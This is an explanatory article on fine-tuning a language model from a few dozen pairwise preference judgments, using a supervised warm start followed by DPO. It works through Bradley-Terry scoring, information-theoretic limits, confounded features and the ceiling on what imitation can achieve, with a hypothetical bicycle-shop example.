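# Training a language model on a few dozen pairwise preference judgments: supervised warm start, then preference refinement

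## The two-stage recipe and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the ways a piece of text might continue. Companies train these models on very large collections of text, then train them further so that their answers suit users. Much of this further training, or fine-tuning, relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The response they pick is called the preferred response, and the other is the rejected response. Someone with only a few dozen comparisons commonly uses them in two stages. A warm start trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, and preference refinement then trains it on the preferred and rejected responses together.

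"A few dozen" means roughly 10 to 100 comparisons, which is very few by the field's standards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 5,000 human judgments to change a model's writing style and counted that as very little data. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) says that training directly on comparisons usually requires 10,000 pairs or more. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did study budgets of 10, 25 and 100 comparisons per user, though most of its users were simulated.

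The most common reason for a small budget is that the model must learn one person's taste. At half a minute per comparison, 40 comparisons take twenty minutes and 5,000 take about 42 hours. The task may also be so specialised that few people can judge it, as in parts of medicine or law, or the prompts may be private letters that should not be shared with hired annotators. Comparisons suit these situations because they are fairly easy to make. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

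In a hypothetical example, the owner of a bicycle repair shop wants a model to draft replies to customers' e-mails. The owner takes 40 old e-mails, has an ordinary chat model write two replies to each, and marks the better one. The owner likes short, plain replies and chooses the shorter one in 34 of the 40 pairs. In the other six, the owner chooses the longer reply because the shorter one leaves out something the customer needs, such as the price.

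A system can use such choices without training a model. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a procedure that generates a pool of responses to one prompt, asks the user about pairs of them, and returns one response from the pool. But the shop owner wants to answer 40 questions once and get better drafts for every later e-mail, which requires changing the model itself.

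### Probabilities, and what fine-tuning does to them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

For any one prompt, the model is a probability distribution over responses, and running it means drawing a response from that distribution. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The product shrinks quickly as replies get longer, and a reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. People therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability is about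 −1.7 for the three-token reply and about −139 for the 200-token one. Values closer to zero mean a more probable response, and longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the effect by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model (one already trained to answer requests), names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Someone adapting a model to one person or one task nearly always starts from an instruction-tuned model, because 40 comparisons are too few to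 use any of them on teaching it to answer requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a model. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the log-probability of a desired response to a prompt, token by token. A response that a person wrote or edited for this purpose is called a demonstration. SFT works just as well on text from a model, provided the text is worth imitating.

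Adjusting billions of weights using 40 examples takes a lot of compute and risks overfitting, where the model reproduces its training examples but does badly on anything new. This is why LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is popular. It freezes the original weights and, alongside a large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is the change to that matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. With thin matrices of width 16, a common setting according to Szep and colleagues, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead, or 0.8% as many.

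### From choices to scores

The shop owner's marks say which reply won and nothing about by how much. The standard way to get numbers out of them is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

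$$P(y_A \text{ beats } y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

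The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a difference in scores from the choices made. The owner chose the shorter reply in 34 cases out of 40, or 85%. If only length mattered, the shorter reply would have to score higher by $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, about 1.73. This treats the six exceptions as chance, but the owner had a reason for each of them. A score that also took account of missing information would fit better, but the formula doesn't specify what the score should depend on. *Lecture 8*, from a course on training models with human feedback, lists broader problems with assuming a single hidden score. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how a question is framed, can be circular, and have many dimensions that one number can't capture. Most methods use Bradley-Terry anyway, because it is simple and works tolerably well.

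A reward model extends the scores to responses that nobody has compared. It is usually a language model whose final output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts this model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The classic procedure then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to shift the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

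*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses neither the separate reward model nor the trial and error. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and measures how much training has changed the log-probability of each response relative to that copy. This change, multiplied by a setting called beta, serves as the response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that a large beta keeps the model close to the reference, while a small beta lets it move further away.

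### The recipe, run once

The shop owner starts with an instruction-tuned model and 40 e-mails, each with two replies, one marked as preferred. One of the e-mails asks whether a repair is finished. The preferred reply is "Yes, it's ready. We're open until six." The rejected one thanks the customer for getting in touch, describes the work and offers further help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model assigns a log-probability of −12 to the preferred reply and −70 to the rejected one.

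The warm start is SFT on only the 40 preferred replies, so the model gets no information about the 40 the owner rejected. Each step makes the owner's chosen wording a little more probable, so the short reply might rise from −12 to −8. The long reply can move in either direction because it isn't in the training data; suppose it ends at −68. Most of the preferred replies are short, so the model's drafts for new e-mails should also get shorter.

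Preference refinement also uses the rejected replies, which the warm start left out. The owner freezes a copy of the warm-started model as the reference and runs DPO on all 40 pairs. Suppose the log-probability of the short reply, which the owner chose, rises from −8 to −7, and that of the long one falls from −68 to −75. DPO scores only the change from the reference, so the short reply's large initial lead doesn't count. The short reply has gained 1 and the long one has lost 7, so the gap has widened by 8. With beta at 0.1, this is a score difference of 0.8, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts the probability of the owner's actual choice at 0.69, up from 0.5 at the start of the stage. Lambert similarly describes SFT as working on the next token, while preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

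The result is the original model plus a small file of LoRA matrices. Testing whether it is any better requires e-mails that were not among the 40. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which one model's responses beat another's. If the owner has both the old and the new model answer 50 new e-mails and picks the new model's draft 35 times, the new model's win rate is 70%. Ties need a separate rule. Shen and colleagues, for instance, leave them out of their main figures.

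Those 50 judgments took more of the owner's time than the training data did, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that makes the comparisons in place of a person. Its verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from a DPO-trained model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. The DPO model won 47% of the time when GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it was also asked which was more concise. With human judges, the DPO model won 58% of the time. On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% to 70%, against 65%), but under the simpler instructions it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than the human judges did. That bias would work directly against someone who wants shorter replies.

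### Where the two stages came from

The order of imitation first and comparisons second comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, though early work followed it less consistently than later diagrams suggest. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, trained a reward model on the picks, and then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For their style tasks, they began with SFT on a general collection of books, not on examples of the style they wanted. For summarization, SFT beforehand was only one variant, and human judges preferred the version without it on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. These preferences are weak evidence against SFT, because the version without it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their judges were using copying as a quick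 check for accuracy.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) made SFT the starting point of the whole procedure. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the sequence to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used SFT on demonstrations, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then applied reinforcement learning against the reward model. Many others copied the recipe because people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

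In that work, the first stage used demonstrations that hired labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. The shop owner has written none. The DPO paper describes using the preferred responses as a substitute. In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both responses in each pair. People who reuse a published set of comparisons cannot arrange this, because a different model generated the responses. That model should serve as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a stand-in by SFT on the preferred responses alone, to reduce the mismatch between the model that produced the data and the reference that DPO measures against. They did this in their dialogue experiment, starting from a base model, Pythia-2.8B, and a public collection of 170,000 conversations.

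The passage behind the recipe's first stage was not about small budgets, and its reasoning does not apply to the repair shop. Both replies to every e-mail came from the model the owner is about to train, so the right reference is already on the owner's computer and DPO could start from it at once. If anything, the warm start creates a slight mismatch, because the 80 replies are on-policy (sampled from the model in training) only until the warm start changes that model. With a few dozen comparisons, the case for a warm start therefore has to be that imitating 40 good replies moves the model towards what the owner wants faster, or more reliably, than the comparisons would on their own.

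## How much a few dozen comparisons can reveal

The shop owner's 40 marks can give a model at most 40 bits of information. In information theory, a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. Forty bits would be enough to single out one possibility among about a trillion, but the owner's marks carry far fewer because people choose inconsistently and some choices are easy to predict. If the owner is known to pick the shorter reply 85% of the time, for example, each further mark carries at most 0.61 bits, which is one reason to choose the pairs with care.

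### Counting bits when the answers are noisy

Suppose each mark has a probability $e$ of being the wrong way round, through haste or a passing mood, independently of the others. One mark then carries at most this many bits:

$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2 (1-e)$$

The binary entropy function $H$ measures the uncertainty about whether a given mark has been flipped. It is 0 when no marks are flipped and 1 when half are, in which case the marks are no more informative than coin tosses.

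| Share of answers flipped | Most bits per answer | Most bits in 40 answers | Equally likely hypotheses these could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10% | 0.53 | 21 | 2.5 million |
| 20% | 0.28 | 11 | 2,200 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 7.5 | 190 |

If a quarter of the answers are flipped, the owner can settle about seven either-or questions of style, such as short or long, plain or formal, and greeting or no greeting. Reaching seven requires each pair to divide the remaining hypotheses in half, which pairs of replies to 40 old e-mails won't do.

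The 20% row may be the most realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If flips are independent, two answers agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which equals 0.68 when $e$ is 0.2. They repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" but only 59% of those marked "slightly better". By the same calculation, 40 strong preferences carry up to 15 bits and 40 slight ones about 5. These samples are small, but they suggest that the owner should record how strong each preference is. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found high rates of inconsistency among 20 graduate-level students comparing complex, high-quality responses.

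One pass through the pairs can't show how often the owner makes mistakes. The six choices of the longer reply might be slips, deliberate exceptions, or near-ties where the owner had to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a version of this for groups. Single anonymous answers determine the overall share of people who prefer each response, but they don't separate noise from lasting disagreement or hidden ties. Asking the same person again separates noise from disagreement, and allowing "no preference" identifies the ties. Both take little effort for a shop owner, who could repeat ten of the pairs a few days later.

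Spreading the questions over many people creates a different problem, because the option that wins most comparisons may have the lower average score. Suppose three customers in four prefer short replies by a score difference of 1, and the fourth prefers long ones by 4. The average score favours long replies, yet under the Bradley-Terry formula short ones win about 55% of comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that one answer per person can't recover the average preference, however many people take part. It shows that several answers per person can recover it, and that the number needed grows only slowly as the gap between the options narrows.

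A person can also give more information at a sitting by comparing more than two responses at once. Picking the best of $K$ responses carries up to $\log_2 K$ bits, so the best-of-four choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected carried up to 2 bits each. A full ranking of four responses has 24 possible outcomes and carries up to 4.6 bits. But the person has to read more and will probably make more mistakes.

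The model wrote both replies in each pair, so the only information about the owner is in which reply they preferred, even though the preferred replies contain thousands of tokens. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent point about reinforcement learning, where all the useful information in a model's sampled answers comes from the rewards attached to them. The warm start and preference refinement therefore draw on the same 40 bits at most. If the owner rewrote some of the replies, the edits would add more information.

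### How precisely the scores can be fitted

Taste is usually a matter of degree, while counting hypotheses suits either-or questions. The owner cares about length, plainness and missing prices by different amounts. Suppose a reply's score is a weighted sum of $d$ measurable features like these. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then requires estimating $d$ weights from $n$ comparisons, and the error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

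Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the exact statement. Let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the fitted ones, and $\Delta_i$ the difference in features between the two responses in pair $i$. If the pairs between them vary every feature independently, then with probability at least $1-\delta$:

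$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\cdot\Delta_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted score difference over the pairs the person compared. $C$ is a constant that the proof does not specify. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the scores become more extreme, because a nearly certain choice gives little information about the size of the gap. The result assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of features that are known and fixed in advance, that the features and weights stay within set bounds, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

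Because of its constants, the formula shows how the error scales but can't predict its size. With 50 comparisons and 20 features, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.63. With 1,000 features it is 4.5, about seven times as large, and reducing it to 0.63 would take 2,500 comparisons. For scale, the owner's preference for shorter replies came to a score difference of 1.73, which would be detectable with an error of 0.63 but not with one of 4.5. The usual features in a language model are the outputs of its second-to-last layer, which often number in the thousands, so reward models with only a few weights to fit are attractive.

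Fifty comparisons also can't vary 1,000 features independently, so at least 950 directions in the space of possible weights have no data. Zhu and colleagues handle this by adding a term that needn't change the bound by more than a constant factor, but the guarantee still covers little beyond the kinds of difference that appeared in the pairs. They construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The loss of a cautious method that marks down responses unlike those compared shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They see this as a reason to penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, as DPO does through beta and the reference model.

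### When the comparisons fit more than one explanation

The owner likes short, plain replies. Suppose that in all 40 pairs the shorter reply was also the plainer one, and that a reply's score gains $w_s$ for being shorter and $w_p$ for being plainer. The scores then differ by $w_s + w_p$ in every pair. The owner chose the shorter, plainer reply in 34 of the 40 pairs, which puts this sum at about 1.73 but doesn't determine either weight separately.

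Three possible splits fit the 40 marks equally well, but they make very different predictions about a new pair in which a short, formal reply competes with a long, plain one:

| Weight on shortness | Weight on plainness | Chance that the owner picks the short, formal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.865 | 0.865 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.73 | 15% |

No amount of training on the 40 pairs can distinguish between these rows, and adding a thousand more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. How the trained model behaves on the new pair will depend on the model and the training method, because the owner's marks don't determine it.

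Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem in terms of causal inference. If two features always occur together, their effects can't be separated, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great many comparisons. They recommend building pairs that vary one factor at a time. For example, the owner could compare two equally plain replies of different lengths, then two replies of the same length, one plain and one formal.

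Pairs in which length favors one text and plainness favors the other are especially useful for deciding whether the owner cares only about length or only about plainness. Each answer shifts the odds between those two explanations by a factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Three answers that support the same explanation shift them by a factor of about 180, while the original 40 marks don't shift them at all. If the answers to such pairs are evenly split, the owner probably cares about both qualities.

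Sometimes the owner will have no preference between two equally plain replies of different lengths, and these ties are useful too. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds such ties to DPO training, treating each response as equally likely to be the winner. The loss on a tie is lowest when the model scores both responses the same, so training pushes the weight on length towards zero and leaves plainness to explain the original choices. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. Written reasons can also help a model avoid relying on misleading features. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons without reasons rose from 200 to 2,000, because the extra data reinforced the same misleading features. A method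 that also used people's stated reasons kept improving.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this weakness systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that irrelevant features and noisy answers both made it worse. In large preference datasets, the familiar cause is length, though the preferred responses there tend to be longer, the opposite of the shop owner's taste. Removing length altogether is a crude fix, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two ways of reducing reward models' reliance on length lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people had good reason to want the longer answer. The owner's six exceptions are cases of this kind, because the shorter reply left out something like the price.

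### Why so few bits can change such a large model

Just 10 or 20 bits from a shop owner can change how a model writes, even though its 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, hold about 128 billion bits. Pretraining has already made many ways of writing easy to reach, so the comparisons only have to pick one out rather than specify the weights. If the model already writes in eight styles, each about equally often, identifying the right one takes three bits. Identifying a style that it uses once in a million replies takes about 20.

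In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They tested it by training a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent turns in ten test conversations from 45% to 76%. At the time, this was surprising for so little data, though a demonstration of several hundred words can carry far more information than a comparison.

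Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that the hypothesis held for style but failed elsewhere. When they trained base models on mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. They also trained one model on the LIMA demonstrations and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 15% of problems on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and the mathematics model solved 47%. An LLM judge nonetheless preferred the LIMA model's answers 84% of the time. Win rates are therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they appear, at least for tasks with right and wrong answers.

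Part of the dispute was about what the hypothesis meant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restated it in terms of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, without counting the model's weights toward that length. For the pretrained model Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits was enough to reach 72% on GSM8K, while the pretrained models tested scored between 3% and 30% without help. The earlier objection is somewhat weaker under this definition, because a short program may reach a good score even if the best possible score needs a very long one. Instruction-tuned models needed even shorter programs. Beyond about 10,000 bits, extra length hardly improved their scores, although their earlier training had included data for the same tests.

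These results show that small changes can have large effects, but not that a little feedback is enough to find those changes. The 4,358 bits are about 200 times what 40 comparisons carry at a 10% error rate, and they count only the finished program, not the data used to search for it. Morris and colleagues raised a 7-billion-weight model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training just 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. To find those numbers, they made three passes over 7,500 problems and sampled four answers to each problem on every pass, which produced 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards.

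How much a small budget can achieve therefore depends on how close the model already is to the desired behaviour. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making behaviours more likely when the model can already reach them and extending the range of behaviours it can reach. It notes that good enough demonstrations can extend that range. The shop owner's data contain only replies the model wrote, so they can do little more than make some existing behaviours more common. The 40 marks can't teach the model the shop's prices, though they might well teach it to mention the price of a repair.

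## First stage: supervised training on the preferred outputs

The warm start trains the model to imitate 40 replies that it wrote itself. This limits what the warm start can achieve, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### The loss and a single update

SFT works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For $N$ prompts $x_i$ with preferred replies $y_i$, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the replies:

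$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of reply $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ for the tokens before it. The customer's e-mail usually serves only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write customers' e-mails.

To predict a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Reducing the loss raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the preferred reply to the e-mail asking whether a repair is finished opens with "Yes", and the model would open with "Thanks" 60% of the time, "Yes" 20% and "Hi" 20%. A step of size 1 on the raw scores adds 0.8 to "Yes" and subtracts 0.6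 from "Thanks" and 0.2 from "Hi", which raises the probability of "Yes" from 20% to 47%.

A real update takes much smaller steps, and it changes the weights that produce the scores rather than the scores themselves. The same weights produce the scores for every other e-mail, so 40 examples can affect replies to new e-mails. The correction is also smaller when the token already had a high probability. If "Yes" had started at 98%, its score would have risen by only 0.02.

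If the 40 preferred replies average 150 tokens, they supply 6,000 tokens to predict, but by the earlier count of bits, these add no information about the owner beyond the 40 labels. Many tokens were nearly certain anyway, others concern a customer's name or a bicycle part, and the choices within a reply depend heavily on each other (a formal opening makes a formal ending likely). If the owner had tossed a coin for each pair, the "preferred" replies would be a random sample of the model's own writing, and the weight updates would cancel out on average because the model already matches its own output. With real choices, the owner's selection is the only systematic influence on the updates, but with 40 replies, chance still affects them a good deal.

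### The most that imitating winners can achieve

Suppose the model draws two replies from its distribution $p$ and the owner picks one. Let $W(y)$ be the probability that reply $y$ beats a fresh draw from the model. Reply $y$ can be the preferred one by coming first and beating the second draw, or by coming second and beating the first. Each has probability $p(y\mid x)\,W(y)$, so the preferred replies follow this distribution:

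$$p_{\text{win}}(y\mid x) = 2\,p(y\mid x)\,W(y)$$

A perfect imitator would write replies with exactly these probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, work out how often it would beat the original model. Averaged over the model's own replies, $W$ is ½, because either of two draws is equally likely to win. The imitator's win rate is the average of $W$ over the preferred replies, which is $2\,\mathbb{E}[W^2]$, or:

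$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$$

If the owner always judges consistently and never sees a tie, $W(y)$ is the share of the model's replies that rank below $y$. It is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 2/3. The same win rate follows without algebra. If three replies are drawn and the better of the first two competes with the third, the third wins only if it is the best of all three, which happens one time in three.

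A perfect warm start on the owner's choices produces a model whose drafts beat the original model's two times in three. If the owner picks the wrong draft 20% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from repeated judgments, the trained model's win rate by the owner's true preferences falls to 60%. If the owner also judges the test with that error rate, the measured win rate would be 56%. Zhang and Ranganath checked the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public dataset, and SFT performed about as the formula predicts. Reinforcement learning has a higher theoretical maximum win rate but fell well short of it.

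$W(y)$ can't exceed 1, so imitation can at most double the probability of any reply. Suppose the model writes in the owner's preferred style half the time, and the owner always picks that style when only one reply has it. The style's share among the preferred replies is then 75%. If the model uses the style once in 100 replies, the share rises from 1% to 2%, and there is a 45% chance that none of the 80 drafts uses it.

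Training on the preferred replies can change the model's drafts only slightly. Suppose draft lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 170 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the owner picks the shorter of two drafts 85% of the time, however much they differ in length. The preferred replies then average about 150 tokens. A model that imitated them perfectly would write drafts about 20 tokens shorter on average, which the owner might not notice.

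### Raising the ceiling

The owner can raise the ceiling by choosing from more drafts. The best of four beats a fresh draft four times in five, but the owner has to read twice as much for each e-mail. The owner can also repeat the procedure by having the warm-started model write two new drafts for each e-mail, marking the better one, and training on the new winners. If imitation is perfect, the resulting model beats the warm-started model two times in three and the original model four times in five.

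| How the owner chose the training replies | Win rate of a perfect imitator over the original model |
|---|---|
| Better of two, 20% of answers flipped | 60% |
| Better of two, no mistakes | 67% |
| Best of four, no mistakes | 80% |
| Better of two, then a second round | 80% |
| Better of two, then two more rounds | 89% |

Each extra round requires another 40 judgments. Zhang and Ranganath prove that training only on the clearest winners can also, in principle, give a larger gain, provided the filter tracks the owner's preferences. With 40 pairs, however, a strict filter might leave only 15 replies to learn from. Zhang and Ranganath also suggest collecting more varied drafts, because when two drafts are nearly the same, the owner's choice is close to a coin toss and $W$ stays near ½ for both.

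The largest gains come from text that the model would rarely or never have written. If the owner writes the 40 replies, and they would beat the model's drafts nine times in ten, a model that imitates them perfectly will too. The doubling limit and the 20-token cut no longer apply. If the owner trims each winner to 80 tokens and adds the missing prices, the model has 80-token replies with prices to imitate. A stronger model could also supply the text. But replies unlike the model's usual output are harder to imitate from only 40 examples, and training on another model's text has side effects.

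### Why people put imitation first

One reason for a supervised warm start is that a kind of response the reference model almost never produces may still be rare after DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues ran into a version of this cold-start problem when they trained base models directly on preferences. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes SFT as a direct pull towards an outside target, well suited to cases where the output format has to change drastically. This is a convincing reason to use SFT on demonstrations and edited replies, but a much weaker one for the owner's unedited winners, because training on them can at most double the probability of a rare style.

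Another reason, the need for a stand-in reference model, doesn't apply to the shop owner, who still has the model that wrote the drafts.

A warm start also leaves less for the second stage to do. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 2025) recommends SFT on a subset of the preferred responses, then DPO on the comparisons. According to OpenAI, DPO then needs smaller weight updates because the model already favours the correct responses, and these smaller updates make training more stable, reduce overfitting, speed up convergence and give better results.

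The guide includes no experiment supporting these claims, and its worked example skips the warm start. The example applies DPO directly to GPT-4.1 mini, training on 400 of 500 artificial pairs of friendly and blunt customer-service replies. OpenAI also advises collecting thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, so its recommendation wasn't written for a set of 40. The point about smaller updates has a further problem, because once the warm-started model becomes the reference, DPO measures change from there and doesn't count how far the warm start had already moved. The final model may well end up farther from the original than it would have without a warm start, even if the second stage changes it less.

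OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting jobs on May 7, 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and on July 2 from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It had set January 6, 2027 as the last day for everyone else, but Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI has moved this up to December 15, 2026. GPT-4.1 mini and every fine-tuned version of it shut down on January 14, 2027. A shop owner starting now would need a model with downloadable weights or a different provider, such as Microsoft, which documents a fine-tuning service that uses LoRA.

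### Good examples or clear contrasts

If the preferred responses do most of the teaching, even in DPO, then the owner should spend the time improving them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that they do. They start with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently:

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{preferred}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

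If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $p_{\text{rejected}}$ cancels $p_{\text{ref}}$, and DPO's target becomes the distribution of preferred responses, which is also SFT's target. Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO update is approximately an SFT update plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model when the preferred responses are fixed, the rejected ones come from the model being trained, and beta is small.

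The experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had SFT. Each prompt had five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. DPO training used different pairings of these responses, and the resulting models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor and corrects for length. The starting model scored 12.7. On the larger of the two datasets, with about 42,000 prompts, training with the best response as preferred and the worst as rejected raised the score to 36.5. Pairing the best with the second-best instead lowered the score by only 2.9 points, while pairing the second-worst with the worst lowered it by 10.7.

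That last change also narrowed the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the preferred responses and the size of the gap separately. Raising the preferred responses' reward model scores by about 3 points, with the gap nearly constant, added 7.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. Widening the gap by about 3 points, with the preferred responses unchanged, added 0.8. In another test, plain SFT on the best responses scored 35.8, while DPO with the same preferred responses and rejected responses newly generated by the model scored 37.6.

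This is good evidence that better examples matter more than worse counterexamples when the aim is general quality and there are thousands of prompts. The question isn't settled, however. Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether a larger gap between the two responses helps, and they used a reward model instead of human judgment throughout. Their preferred responses also differed from the rejected ones in overall quality, which probably affects many features of a response at once. The owner's preference concerns only a few traits of replies that are otherwise much alike, and the rejected replies help to show which traits those are. Even so, the owner may gain more from spending two minutes editing a preferred reply than from finding a worse reply to pair with it.

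### What can go wrong

With so little text, the model may memorise it. LoRA trains over 100,000 numbers for each large matrix, more than enough to store 40 short replies. The doubling limit provides a check, because a perfect imitator would at most double a reply's probability, which adds 0.69 to its logarithm. With a consistent judge, the average gain would be only 0.19 per reply. In the invented run of the recipe, the short reply's log probability rose from −12 to −8, a 55-fold increase in probability, and nearly all of that would be memorisation of that reply. If a customer asked the price of a new chain, a model trained this way might answer that the shop is open until six.

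Imitation also copies habits that the preferred replies share by accident. Suppose the model ends half of its replies with "Best wishes" and the owner doesn't care either way. The phrase has about an 8% chance of appearing in at least 26 or at most 14 of the 40 preferred replies. Among a dozen independent habits like this, about one will be that lopsided on average, and SFT will shift the model towards the more common choice, just as it does towards short replies.

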